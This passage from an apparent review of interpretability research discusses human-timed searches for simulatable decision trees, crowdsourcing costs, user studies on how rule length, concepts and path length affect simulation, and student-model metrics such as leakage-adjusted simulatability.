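For step 3, the program fits a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives every untested model an estimate and an uncertainty based on how similar it is to the tested ones. Suppose the starting estimate for every tree is 25 ± 5 seconds, and the first tree tested takes 19 seconds. For a tree with a similarity of 0.9 to the tested one, the estimate becomes 19.6 ± 2.2 seconds. For a tree with a similarity of 0.1, it barely changes, to 24.4 ± 5.0 seconds.

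The program chooses the next model by its lower confidence bound, which is the estimated time μ minus a multiple κ of the uncertainty σ:

$$M_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{M}\; \big(\mu(M) - \kappa\,\sigma(M)\big)$$

Lage and colleagues use κ = 1. If the estimate is 22 ± 2 seconds for tree A and 24 ± 6 seconds for tree B, the bounds are 20 and 18 seconds, so people take the quiz on tree B next. Tree A looks faster on average, but B has a better chance of being much faster, and testing it also gives more information. With κ below 0.5, the program would choose A. Raising κ shifts the search from models close to those that have already done well toward unfamiliar ones.

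The accuracy of the estimates depends on how similarity between models is measured. For trees, the program compares lists of feature importance, which record how much each feature contributes to separating the classes. Another reviewer pointed out that models can look similar by this measure and still differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret. For instance, two trees that both rely mainly on age and education would look nearly identical even if one has three tests and the other forty. If people take 15 seconds with the small tree, the program would estimate about the same time for the large one.

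The Gaussian process also treats every measured time as practically exact, because Lage and colleagues allow for almost no measurement noise when they fit it. The times come from fewer than ten people answering eight questions each, so if people happen to answer slowly for one model, the search becomes less likely to choose any similar model. The search never corrects this error, because it only chooses among models it has not tested.

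### Showing people a network through local trees

A person cannot take a quiz on a neural network directly, so Lage and colleagues propose fitting a small decision tree for each input that imitates the network only near that input. The program draws 10,000 points around the input and records whether the network gives each one the same answer as the input. If more than three quarters of the points get one answer, the program treats the input as far from any decision boundary and fits no tree. Otherwise it fits deeper and deeper trees, up to ten levels, until one matches the network on 90% of the points set aside for checking.

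An input without a local tree gets the full time cap as its score, as though people needed no time at all. The score of a network is thus

$$p(M) \propto s \cdot \overline{\text{HIS}}_{\text{near}} + (1 - s) \cdot T_{\text{cap}}$$

where s is the share of inputs near a boundary and the average covers only those inputs. Suppose the cap is 60 seconds. A network with 30% of its inputs near a boundary and trees that take 20 seconds scores 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54. A network with 10% of its inputs near a boundary and trees that take 40 seconds scores 56. The search would prefer the latter, although its trees take twice as long, because fewer inputs need a tree.

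One reviewer of Lage and colleagues found this the least convincing part, since a network can be easy to explain around every input but hard to understand as a whole. Another was not convinced that the interpretability of the local trees reflects that of the network. The same objection applies to the witness trees for molecules.

The quiz would also need questions about nearby inputs, because a local tree's two answers are "same as for this input" and "different". A question about the input itself would almost always have the answer "same".

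Lage and colleagues trained 250 networks to predict the type of forest cover from 12 features, such as terrain measurements. They set an accuracy threshold of 75%, above the 71% that logistic regression reached. They used these networks only in simulations and quizzed people only on decision trees, so the method has not been used to optimize any deep network on human feedback.

### Four interpretability proxies that disagree

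Before involving people, Lage and colleagues simulated the search with four interpretability proxies in place of response time: average path length, the average number of different features on a path, the number of nodes (tests and end points together), and the number of features the whole tree uses. A small example shows how these can conflict:

| Measure | Tree that tests age at seven thresholds | Tree that tests three features once each |
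|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 3 | 2 |
| Features per path | 1 | 2 |
| Nodes | 15 | 7 |
| Features used | 1 | 3 |

The tree with three features is better on path length and number of nodes, while the tree that only tests age is better on both feature counts. Either could be easier for a person to follow. Answering three questions about age amounts to placing one number on a scale, whereas the other tree requires the reader to look up two different values.

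In the simulation, Lage and colleagues took the best model by one proxy and checked its rank by each of the others. They found that the best model by one proxy can rank very badly by another. Tree regularization optimizes average path length, so it could lead to a poor choice of model if people on some task care about the number of features rather than path length.

A rough measurement of human response time may therefore be more useful for choosing a model than a precise measurement of a proxy. An experiment tested this by treating one proxy as the true measure and computing it on only a few inputs, since people cannot answer a thousand questions per model. The model that scored best was usually closer to the true best than the one chosen by a different proxy computed on 1,000 inputs. This held for both trees and networks, although the networks needed more inputs.

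The simulation makes human testing look somewhat more reliable than it would be in practice. The number of nodes and the number of features in a tree are the same for every input, so a single input gives their exact values, and only the two path measures can have error from sampling few inputs. Computed path lengths also have no noise, whereas two people can take very different times over the same question, so the simulation leaves out the error from asking few people.

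Finally, they ran the whole search 100 times for each proxy, testing ten models per run, and compared it with picking ten models at random. The search did better on every dataset and proxy they report. Random picking is a weak baseline, since the best of ten trees drawn at random from 500 ranks about 45th on average. Still, the comparison shows that similarity between models carries some information about their proxy scores, even though the similarity measure is weak.

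### The runs with people

Lage and colleagues then ran the search on response times from machine-learning graduate students and postdocs, with seven participants in the census run and nine in the mushroom run. Each participant took ten eight-question quizzes, one for each model the search chose, and then two quizzes on models that proxies had picked for comparison. Each mean response time averages about 56 answers for census and 72 for mushroom. Accuracy was always above 85%, so fast but wrong answers probably did not distort the results much.

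Response times fell during the search and ended close to those for the comparison models. None of the differences were statistically significant, which Lage and colleagues attribute to the small number of participants.

Part of the fall could come from practice, because people saw the later models after answering dozens of similar questions. To check this, Lage and colleagues had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person's mean time fell by about two seconds, which they consider small next to the differences between models. But one person's improvement is weak evidence of how much the others improved. Repeating the first model's quiz at the end of each run, or mixing in randomly chosen models at every stage, would have been more informative.

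Although the search had no access to the proxies, it settled on models with short paths and few nodes for the mushroom data and models with few features for the census data. Lage and colleagues conclude that different notions of interpretability matter to people on different datasets.

That conclusion is plausible but is based on a single run per dataset, with different numbers of participants and no significant differences. The quiz format may also have influenced the result, because each question lists the values of all the features in the tree, so a tree with more features gives participants a longer list to search. The number of features might matter less in a hospital where the software shows the patient's values next to each test.

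The most serious objection, from a reviewer of Lage and colleagues, is that none of the models from the human search beat a model chosen by an easily computed proxy. The response times also seemed to vary too much to support firm conclusions about which proxy people prefer. After Lage and colleagues replied, the reviewer accepted that the work provides evidence for the proxies, but thought it would be easier to test them directly, on models that vary along each proxy.

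Each of the four proxies has one top-ranked model, apart from ties, so people could take four quizzes instead of ten, and the model they respond to fastest could be chosen. The full search is worth the extra quizzes only if people find some model easy that every known proxy ranks low, and no such model appeared in these runs.

### Why crowdsourcing did not work

Lage and colleagues had planned to recruit participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They abandoned this after a pilot with two trees, one with a medium average path length and one with a high one. Each participant answered 16 questions about one tree for $2:

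| Tree | Participants | Mean time | Standard error | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium path length | 33 | 31.6 s | 3.0 s | 26.9 s |
| High path length | 24 | 30.9 s | 2.3 s | 30.3 s |

People's mean response time was slightly shorter with the longer paths, but their median time was longer. The uncertainty is larger than either difference. These numbers already exclude people who failed the practice questions and those who took less than five seconds or more than five minutes on any question.

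A full run at this sample size would have cost about $1,000 and still could not have been used to distinguish such trees, because the standard error of the difference between the two means is about 3.8 seconds. Reducing it to one second, enough to detect a difference of two or three seconds, would take about 14 times as many participants and raise the cost to roughly $14,000 per run.

Much of the variance comes from differences between people. A slow reader is slow on every tree, and if each person sees only one tree, the slowness raises that tree's measured time. When the same people take every quiz, these differences largely cancel out, which is why the runs with seven and nine people had less noise than the pilot. The study of contrastive explanations also corrects for these differences, by subtracting each participant's average from their times. On Mechanical Turk, using the same people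 would have meant contacting them again after every round of the search, which Lage and colleagues considered difficult.

They recommend running such studies with the people who will use the models, since those people know the task and have more patience. For a clinical model, that would mean asking busy doctors to answer about a hundred questions each.

Starting with better predictions of response time could reduce the number of quizzes. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (Liao, Belo and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to interface design, where a program also searches for the best option by testing people. The program learns from models of users before it is tested with real ones. A search over trees could similarly start with a Gaussian process that predicts slower responses for longer paths and more features, then correct these predictions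 after each quiz.

### What the search gives up in accuracy

The threshold limits how much accuracy the search can lose. On the census data, trees reach at most 83% accuracy on the validation set and the threshold is 80%, so the chosen tree is at most three percentage points less accurate than the best tree. On the mushroom data, the limit is five points, which may be a lot for deciding which mushrooms to eat, since a rule at that limit is wrong for one mushroom in twenty.

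The actual loss of accuracy is unknown, because Lage and colleagues do not report accuracy on held-out data. The thresholds are also based on comparisons between trees. If a large neural network could reach 87% on the census data, choosing a tree at 80% would mean losing seven percentage points, and the method would not reveal this.

### Searching every accurate tree

For small trees, the collection can contain every good tree instead of a random sample of 500. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) describes TreeFARMS, an algorithm that finds every tree whose score, a combination of errors and size, is within a chosen margin of the best possible. In one setting with a 15% margin, it found a trillion trees for COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The program stores the trees compactly and can draw random samples in which every tree is equally likely.

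Nobody can time people on a trillion trees, so a search like that of Lage and colleagues would still have to choose which ones to time. But it could draw on the full range of accurate trees, whereas trees from randomly chosen training settings may leave out whole kinds. *TimberTrek* (2022) instead displays the complete set at several levels of detail and lets people browse it and pick a tree they trust. This takes one person's judgment instead of a series of quizzes, and that person can reject a tree for reasons that can't be seen in response times, such as a test that makes no medical sense.

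### Asking which model looks simpler

Judgments of interpretability take far less time to collect than reliable response times, and several later methods use such judgments to train models. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) uses these judgments to search for formulas. Its program evolves a population of 256 formulas over 50 generations by recombining and altering them, favouring those that are both accurate and easy to interpret. During the ten minutes this takes, the user sees pairs of formulas and picks the more interpretable one in each.

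A small neural network learns to predict the answers from six properties of a formula, including its size, its number of constants and the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic. For each pair, training minimizes

$$l\,\big(\hat\psi_1 - \hat\psi_2\big)$$

where ψ̂₁ and ψ̂₂ are the network's interpretability scores for the two formulas, and l is −1 if the user chose the first and 1 if the user chose the second. Training therefore raises the score of the chosen formula relative to the other. The program asks about the formulas whose scores are most uncertain, for much the same reason that the search by Lage and colleagues tests uncertain models.

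Virgolin and colleagues tested the method with 61 engineering students on two datasets, one on Boston house prices and one on German credit approval. At the end, each student compared formulas from their own run with equally accurate ones evolved for small size or for a general interpretability score. That score came from an earlier survey in which 334 people worked through formulas by hand, so it partly measures simulatability.

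The students had no clear preference among the simplest formulas. For more complex ones, Virgolin and colleagues report that students preferred the personalized formulas over those from the general score by almost 15% on the Boston data and 10% on the German data. Students also preferred the personalized formulas over formulas evolved for small size by 20% on the Boston data, but they preferred the small formulas by about 7% on the German data.

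The method lost some accuracy. Among formulas of medium interpretability, its squared error on the Boston test data was 28.9, compared with 25.0 for the general score and 24.2 for size. Virgolin and colleagues attribute the loss to noise in the score, which keeps changing while the program searches.

The students' notions of interpretability were similar on average, though a few differed strongly from the rest. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings of the formulas and 1 is the difference expected between random rankings, two students' rankings differed by 0.13 on average, while a student's ranking differed by 0.25 from a ranking based on size. Asking people therefore captured something that size misses, but one score learned from a group might have served most of these students nearly as well as a personal one.

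The students did not know what the variables stood for, and nobody timed them or asked them to calculate anything. Their choices measure how simple a formula looks, which may differ from how easily a person can simulate it. For example, one formula from the Boston runs looks more complicated than it is because it contains a variable divided by itself, which anyone who works through the formula sees is equal to 1.

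### Training a network on people's decisions

Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) knew of only one other interpretability method that used human responses directly in training, that of Lage and colleagues. Their own method, in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, goes further by adjusting a network's weights according to how people respond. The network turns each input into an image, such as a scatterplot or a drawn face, which a person uses to make a decision.

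A person's decision has no gradient with respect to the network's weights, which is the same difficulty that average path length presents. The solution is similar too. Training repeats three steps:

1. Show people the network's current pictures and record their decisions.
2. Train a second network to predict those decisions from the pictures.
3. Adjust the first network so that, according to the second, people would decide correctly more often.

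Like the path-length estimator, the second network only has to be accurate near the current weights, and it needs refitting as the pictures change.

In one experiment, each input was a cloud of 40 points in three dimensions that looked like an X or an O from the right angle and like noise from most others. The network had to learn the right angle. Twelve computer-science students labelled 15 plots per round, and their average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth. Nobody told them the right answers, so the improvement probably came mainly from better plots. A machine classifier could reach perfect accuracy with a view that people found unintelligible, so optimizing for the machine alone would not have been enough.

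In another experiment, Mechanical Turk workers made about 6,000 decisions on whether to approve loans. The network advised them through the expression of a face that represented the software, not the applicant. People who saw only the loan data were right 57.5% of the time, and after six rounds of training, people who also saw the face were right 69% of the time. People who saw a predicted probability instead of the face did about as well, and the network that supplied these probabilities reached 73% on its own.

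Crowdsourcing was usable here partly because the program needed only "approve" or "deny" from each person and combined several people's answers for each loan. Hilgard and colleagues still had trouble with it. They found that bonuses made no meaningful difference to performance, and they cite evidence that about a quarter of workers do several tasks at once or take breaks, which would make any measurement of response time unreliable.

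These networks are trained on human feedback, but not for simulatability. A loan officer who is shown a worried face by the network cannot work out how the network arrived at it. The method suits tasks where the aim is a good decision, but not audits that require following the model's reasoning, such as checking whether a model predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma.

### Concepts that people accept or reject

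Lage and Doshi-Velez, who also worked on the 2018 method, later had people shape a model's inputs instead of choosing among finished models. Hospital records contain thousands of detailed codes for diagnoses and drugs, while clinicians think in broader concepts such as anxiety. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) defines each concept as a list of codes, and a patient has the concept if at least one of those codes appears in the record. A logistic regression with one weight per concept then predicts the outcome.

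The user starts each list with one code, such as generalized anxiety. The program then proposes further codes, and the user accepts or rejects each one. For each proposal, the program finds the 5% of remaining codes that would most improve the predictions. From these it picks the one the user is most likely to accept, judging by the user's earlier answers about codes that tend to occur in the same patients. The program makes ten proposals per list, so no list can exceed 11 codes. A person can check these lists and add up the weights by hand, so the finished model is simulatable in Lipton's sense.

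Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method on restaurant reviews, where the task is to predict a good or bad rating from the words used, and on records of patients with depression, where it is to predict whether a patient will receive an atypical antipsychotic. The classes are balanced, so guessing is right half the time. Accuracy on held-out data was as follows:

| Model | Restaurant reviews | Psychiatric records |
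|---|---|---|
| Concepts from accept/reject feedback | 0.780 | 0.606 |
| Sparse logistic regression on the original features | 0.696 | 0.588 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 0.909 | 0.635 |
| Random forest (a combination of many trees) | 0.935 | 0.670 |

A model built from approved concepts is thus less accurate than the most accurate alternative, by 0.155 on the reviews and 0.064 on the psychiatric records. There are no corresponding figures for the original 2018 search. The concept model is still more accurate than a regression on a few original features, so on these tasks grouping the features makes the model more accurate as well as easier to read.

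In this test, a program simulated the user and accepted every feature on a list the researchers prepared. Lage and Doshi-Velez leave open how accurately real people can give this kind of feedback, and a person might well approve a code that makes the concept worse.

Other researchers let people correct concept bottleneck models, which are neural networks that first estimate concepts with names or descriptions people can understand, and then predict the outcome from those estimates alone. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) lets experts delete concepts that should play no part in the prediction, then retrains the model to match the experts' preferences. This is useful when the concepts were discovered automatically, because some of them may be spurious.

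Labelling concepts takes a lot of human time, and *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) reduces it by requesting the labels expected to teach its model the most. The model estimates which of two responses people would prefer, using concepts such as helpfulness and correctness. The paper reports that choosing labels this way speeds up the learning of concepts without making the predicted preferences less accurate.

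People can also correct concepts while using a finished model, which changes a prediction but not the model. In the experiments of *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants can override the model's estimate of whether a concept is present, such as language in an email meant to cause fear. They can set a concept only to present or absent, because intermediate values would be hard to interpret. The final step is a logistic regression, which a person can calculate by hand if there are few concepts. Separate classifiers estimate the concepts, and their calculations are far too long to do by hand, so a person can simulate the model only after taking its concept estimates as given.

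## Whether people find the favoured models easier to simulate

Shortening a mimic tree's paths is useful only if people find shorter paths easier to follow. Lage and colleagues timed people to search for models that were easy to simulate, but their results could not settle this because fewer than ten people took part and the models differed in several ways at once. Controlled experiments change one property at a time and measure how long people take and how often they are right. Most of these experiments use rules or weighted sums instead of trees, so they provide only indirect evidence about path length.

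### Longer rules, new concepts and repeated terms

In two Harvard studies, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* and a larger sequel by Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, participants applied rules about aliens. One rule recommends dairy or vegetables for an alien that is calm, or that is grumpy in the rain. Using aliens kept participants from relying on their knowledge of food, and every question concerned a new alien. A second version used the same logic to match medicines to symptoms, to make the decisions feel more serious.

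The researchers wrote the rules by hand as decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules that a reader scans for the one that applies. They varied three properties:

- **Length:** the number of lines, from 2 to 10, and the number of terms in each conclusion, 2 or 5.
- **New concepts:** between one and five concepts that the rules define and then use, such as "windy" for an alien that is coughing or checking the news. Some rule sets gave the concept a name on its own line, and others wrote out its definition wherever it applied.
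- **Repetition:** how often the same input appears in different rules, up to five times.

In the 2018 study, participants saw an input, the rules and a recommendation, and said whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The 2019 study added forward simulation and a counterfactual question about whether the answer would change if one observation changed. Participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second.

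The studies recruited 600 and 900 people on Mechanical Turk, but analysed only the 452 and 367 who passed a set of practice questions. Many of the others were probably clicking through for the payment. Still, the 2019 analysis excluded six in ten people, so its results describe a minority who could already do the task.

The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds:

| Change to the rules | 2018, recipes | 2018, medicines | 2019, recipes | 2019, medicines |
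|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the inputs | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

In both studies, each new concept slowed people more than each extra line or repetition. Over the whole range tested in 2019, going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, and going from two lines to ten added about 9. The two effects were closer in 2018, at 18 to 34 seconds for concepts and 26 to 30 for lines. One more repetition added about two seconds in 2018 and had no statistically significant effect in either version in 2019. Lage and colleagues point out that researchers who design decision sets have concentrated on reducing this kind of overlap.

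They report that length had a significant effect only in the recipe version, but their table shows stronger evidence in the medicine version, so the sentence probably swaps the two. Each extra line also adds about three times as much time in the 2018 paper as in the 2019 paper, and neither explains why. These figures are therefore better for ranking the properties than for predicting how long people will take to simulate a particular model.

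People were 8 to 15 seconds faster when a concept's definition appeared in full each time than when the rules used a name for it. The researchers had expected names to help, since a name shortens every rule that uses it. Readers may have been slower with names because they had to look up the definition on another line.

The accuracy results are harder to interpret. The 2018 paper reports that complexity affected accuracy much less than response time, and describes its accuracy estimates as the output of a logistic regression. But with at most 1,056 answers per experiment, no logistic regression could give estimates as precise as those reported. The estimates make sense as changes in the share of correct answers, in which case each added line lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for recipes and 1.7 for medicines, or roughly 9 and 14 points between two lines and ten. Accuracy was slightly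 higher with new concepts, perhaps because they made people more careful.

In the 2019 study, none of the three properties had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues believe that because participants were told to be accurate, they spent longer on harder tasks instead of making more mistakes. Their pilot studies support this, since people under time pressure made many more mistakes. A doctor in an emergency may face conditions closer to those in the pilots than in the main experiment.

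The kind of question affected people's performance more than most properties of the rules did. In the length experiment, counterfactual questions took 14 seconds longer than simulation questions for recipes and 21 seconds longer for medicines, and people got more of them wrong. The 2019 estimates imply that someone who answers 95% of the simulation questions correctly would get about 80% of the counterfactual ones right. Wu and colleagues suggest that clinicians audit a model by changing a patient's values, which would be the harder of the two tasks.

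Neither study varied path length. A person using a decision set has to search the whole list, while each test in a tree leads to the next, so the number of lines in a decision set is more like a tree's total size than its average path length. The finding about concepts applies more readily to trees. Path length counts every test equally, but a test on something the reader must first work out takes longer than a test on a number in the patient's chart. Path length also leaves out the time needed to work out an organ-failure score to find the right regional tree.

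### Trees, rules and small networks

For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work through decision trees, logistic regressions and very small neural networks. They trained the models on artificial data that every model could classify perfectly. Each participant ran a model on an input, then said what it would predict after a small change to one value. For the logistic regressions and networks, a form led people through the arithmetic box by box. The paper's example of a network with two inputs requires 18 multiplications, plus additions.

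Slack and colleagues used the number of operations the computer performs to make a prediction as a single measure of difficulty for all three kinds of model. As this number rose, people took longer and fewer got both questions right. Trees and logistic regressions were easier than networks, and people could no longer do the tasks with the largest networks.

For a tree, the operation count depends only on path length. Each test adds three operations (looking up the value, comparing it, and checking whether the path has ended), so a path with five tests takes 17 operations and one with ten takes 32. Within trees, the two measures therefore always rank predictions in the same order. Among these experiments, the most direct support for path length is the link between longer calculations and both more mistakes and more time.

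The operation count is cruder for comparing different kinds of model, because checking whether a path has ended, which a reader does without noticing, counts the same as multiplying −85 by −2.42. A logistic regression can have a long mimic tree but take only a few multiplications, and the operation count reflects this better than path length does. A reader without a calculator might still prefer the tree.

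Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, compared trees and neural networks that control a simulated car. Their trees end in short formulas instead of fixed answers. In a similar tree for landing a spacecraft, one path has three tests and then sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2. Thirty-four participants, with an average age of 25, calculated the acceleration and lane change for three traffic situations with each of three models: a tree, the same tree written as a paragraph, and a neural network.

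People calculated the tree's outputs more accurately than the network's (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both more interpretable (p < 0.001). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly, though with 34 people the study could have detected only a large difference.

Practice did not help. People were fastest and most accurate on the first situation, either because they grew tired afterwards or because that situation was easier. A picture of the traffic did not significantly raise the interpretability ratings.

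The study confirms that people can simulate a small tree better than a network, which hardly anyone would dispute. It does not show whether a tree with paths of three tests is easier to simulate than one with paths of six, although tree regularization gives up accuracy to shorten paths in this way. Paleja and colleagues write that the relationship between tree depth and interpretability is not clear.

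The way a model is written can matter as much as its size. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes rules in which one condition can cover several values of a feature. The researchers asked 70 undergraduates in a machine-learning class to understand rule models for a credit-card dataset and use each one to predict two cases. The students took less than half as long with the new rules as with those from two competing programs, CBA and Ripper, and the new rules tied for the highest accuracy. The new rules were both shorter and more compactly written, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. An ordinary decision tree that tests one value at a time needs several tests to express a condition that covers several values, and its path length counts them all.

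Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people assessing credit preferred decision tables to other kinds of model and used them more accurately, according to Lage and colleagues' review of earlier work. A decision table lists every combination of conditions with its outcome. The same review cites a 1992 study in which people preferred trees to tables for games, so the better format may depend on the task.

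Lavrač's 1999 report that doctors preferred longer trees is the best-known case against short ones. It need not conflict with the response times, because the doctors were expressing a preference. A doctor judging whether a tree is medically credible may want it to include the measurements a colleague would ask about, even if the extra tests change few predictions. Those tests don't help someone who only has to work out the tree's answer. A longer tree can therefore be harder to simulate but better to review, and a penalty on path length favours simulation.

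### Can a person follow 25 tests?

Wu and colleagues did not derive their 2017 limit of 25 tests, or the lower limits in their later papers, from an experiment. Lage and colleagues also set their ten-level cap on local trees without one, assuming that people could not interpret deeper trees. None of the studies above timed people on paths of 25 tests.

Time alone would probably not rule out a path of 25 tests. In the Mechanical Turk pilot for the human search, people took about 31 seconds to answer a question about a tree with at most seven tests on a path. If time grows in proportion, a path of 25 tests would take almost two minutes. That is reasonable for one prediction about one patient, but predicting five outcomes for each of 20 patients on a ward would take more than three hours.

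Mistakes are a bigger problem, because a single wrong turn can lead to the wrong end point. If people misread one test in 50, they would follow a path of five tests correctly 90% of the time and a path of 25 tests only 60% of the time. With a yes/no prediction, some wrong paths still end at the right answer, so accuracy would fall less, perhaps to 80%. The 2% error rate is a guess, but it would give 87% accuracy on a path of seven tests, and participants in the human search were right more than 85% of the time on trees with at most seven tests. Slack and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls as operations increase also suggests that people would do worse on a path of 25 tests, which would take 77 operations.

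A reader following a tree only has to remember where they are in it, so working memory is less of an obstacle than it may seem. It matters when the reader wants to explain the result. Psychologists often cite George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind. After 25 tests, a clinician would know the prediction but could hardly remember all 25 conditions to tell a patient which ones had decided it.

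A tree with an average path of 25 would also have an odd shape, a long chain that splits off one small group after another. In the sepsis trees of the journal version, every end point had to hold at least 1,000 of about 100,000 patient-hours, which allows at most about 100 end points. A balanced tree with 100 end points averages fewer than seven tests per path. An auditor would find the chain tedious, and a clinician would often have to go through most of it.

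The claim is more plausible if Wu and colleagues' published path lengths do not count tests, as their printed sepsis trees suggest. If the one sepsis tree they don't print is like the other four, the published total is nearly five times the number of tests, and a published length of 25 would mean about five tests. People can certainly follow five tests. But then the limit describes the trees they happened to print, and is not evidence that anyone can work through 25 comparisons without a mistake.

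### Simulating a model and deciding well with it

Even a model that people can simulate easily may not help them make better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model trained on past sales.

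The researchers varied only how they presented the model. It used either eight features or two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some people saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The two- and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for the apartments in the main comparisons, so any difference in people's behaviour must come from the presentation. This makes the design stronger than a comparison of two models that also predict differently.

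In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, by a wide margin. This supports simpler models, but seeing the weights did not always help. People who saw all eight weights guessed worse than any other group, including those who saw no weights. Someone who sees only predictions can learn roughly what the model does from ten examples, whereas someone who sees eight weights may start arithmetic and not finish it. The model with eight visible weights would still count as simulatable by Lipton's definition, since a person can do its eight multiplications and add up the results by hand.

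Better simulation did not lead people to use the model more. On ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-feature model deviated from its predictions as much as people with the opaque eight-feature model deviated from theirs, even though those with the clear model reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On average, people with any version of the model would have made better estimates by copying its predictions, but they still did better than people with no model.

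The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake by the model. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the bathrooms alone added $1,050,000 to the predicted price. Contrary to what advocates of transparency would expect, people who saw the weights, and so could see why the prediction was too high, stayed closer to it than people who did not.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to a tenth to match the rest of the country, gave the same results. The results changed in a third experiment, with 1,000 people, where participants first estimated the prices of all twelve apartments, then heard about the model and could revise their estimates. This time, those who saw the weights corrected the price estimates for the unusual apartments as well as those who didn't.

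Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The weights may overload people with numbers, so they don't notice anything odd about the apartment. People may also anchor on the last figure they wrote down. In the first two experiments, that figure was their guess at the model's prediction, and people who simulated the clear model well had just written down a price that was too high. In the third experiment, it was their own earlier estimate.

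The fourth experiment, with 800 people, partly separated these explanations. People no longer guessed the model's prediction, so their own simulation could not serve as an anchor, yet those who saw the weights still corrected the model less. Half the participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, people corrected the model more, and those who saw the weights no longer differed significantly from those who did not. Overload therefore seems to be at least part of the cause.

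A hospital could apply both remedies by asking doctors for their own assessment before showing them the tree, and by having its software flag patients who are unlike those in the training data. The flag would be particularly useful with a mimic tree, which may not match the network's predictions for small groups of unusual patients.

In these experiments, laypeople used linear models of apartment prices, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that results might differ for trees or for experts working in their own field. People read a tree one comparison at a time, which may overload them less than a column of weights. Doctors also know more about patients than most people know about Manhattan apartments. But the few clinicians who have commented on tree-regularized models mostly checked whether the tree included the right measurements, which would not reveal a wrong weight on a sensible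 feature.

Transparency clearly helped the researchers in the apartment study. They chose the apartments with extra bathrooms because they could see from the weights that the model would overprice them. Finding such cases with an opaque model would have taken much more work. The researchers looked for the model's weak points in advance, without estimating a price or seeing a prediction, while the participants had to judge one apartment at a time. A simulatable model may therefore help the person who approves it for a hospital more than the doctor who uses it to treat patients.

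## Models standing in for the human simulator

Timing people, as Lage and colleagues did, is slow and expensive, so many researchers replace the person with a second model, called the student or the simulator. The student uses explanations to predict the outputs of the first model, the teacher. Explanations score higher the more they improve these predictions, and researchers can use that score in training to produce better explanations.

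Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, define simulation accuracy as the share of unseen inputs x on which the student S and the teacher T give the same output:

$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big]$$

This measure is the same as a mimic tree's fidelity, except that a student replaces the tree. The value of the explanations is the accuracy of a student given them minus the accuracy of an otherwise identical student without them. The subtraction is necessary because a student can often predict the teacher's outputs without having learned how it works. For example, if a film-review classifier is right about 93.5% of reviews, a student that judges every review correctly matches it 93.5% of the time but predicts none of its mistakes.

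### Explanations that give away the answer

Suppose a model is asked what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. It picks "exhaustion" from three choices and explains that such runners are likely to be exhausted. A student model can name that answer from the explanation without reading the question, which researchers call leakage. In the extreme case, the explanation is "the answer is C", which produces perfect simulation accuracy but reveals nothing about how the model works.

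Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the model's output from the explanation alone. They calculate the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then average the two:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\big)$$

Each gain is the simulator's accuracy with the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone. A made-up example with 100 questions shows the effect:

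| Explanations | Questions | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | +25 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 10 | 8 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 70 | 88 | +18 points |

The adjusted score is (25 − 10) / 2 = 7.5 points, less than half the raw gain of 18. The explanations that don't state the answer mislead the simulator.

Leakage alone does not make an explanation bad. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak the answer for about 85% of common-sense questions and about 97% of examples in SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

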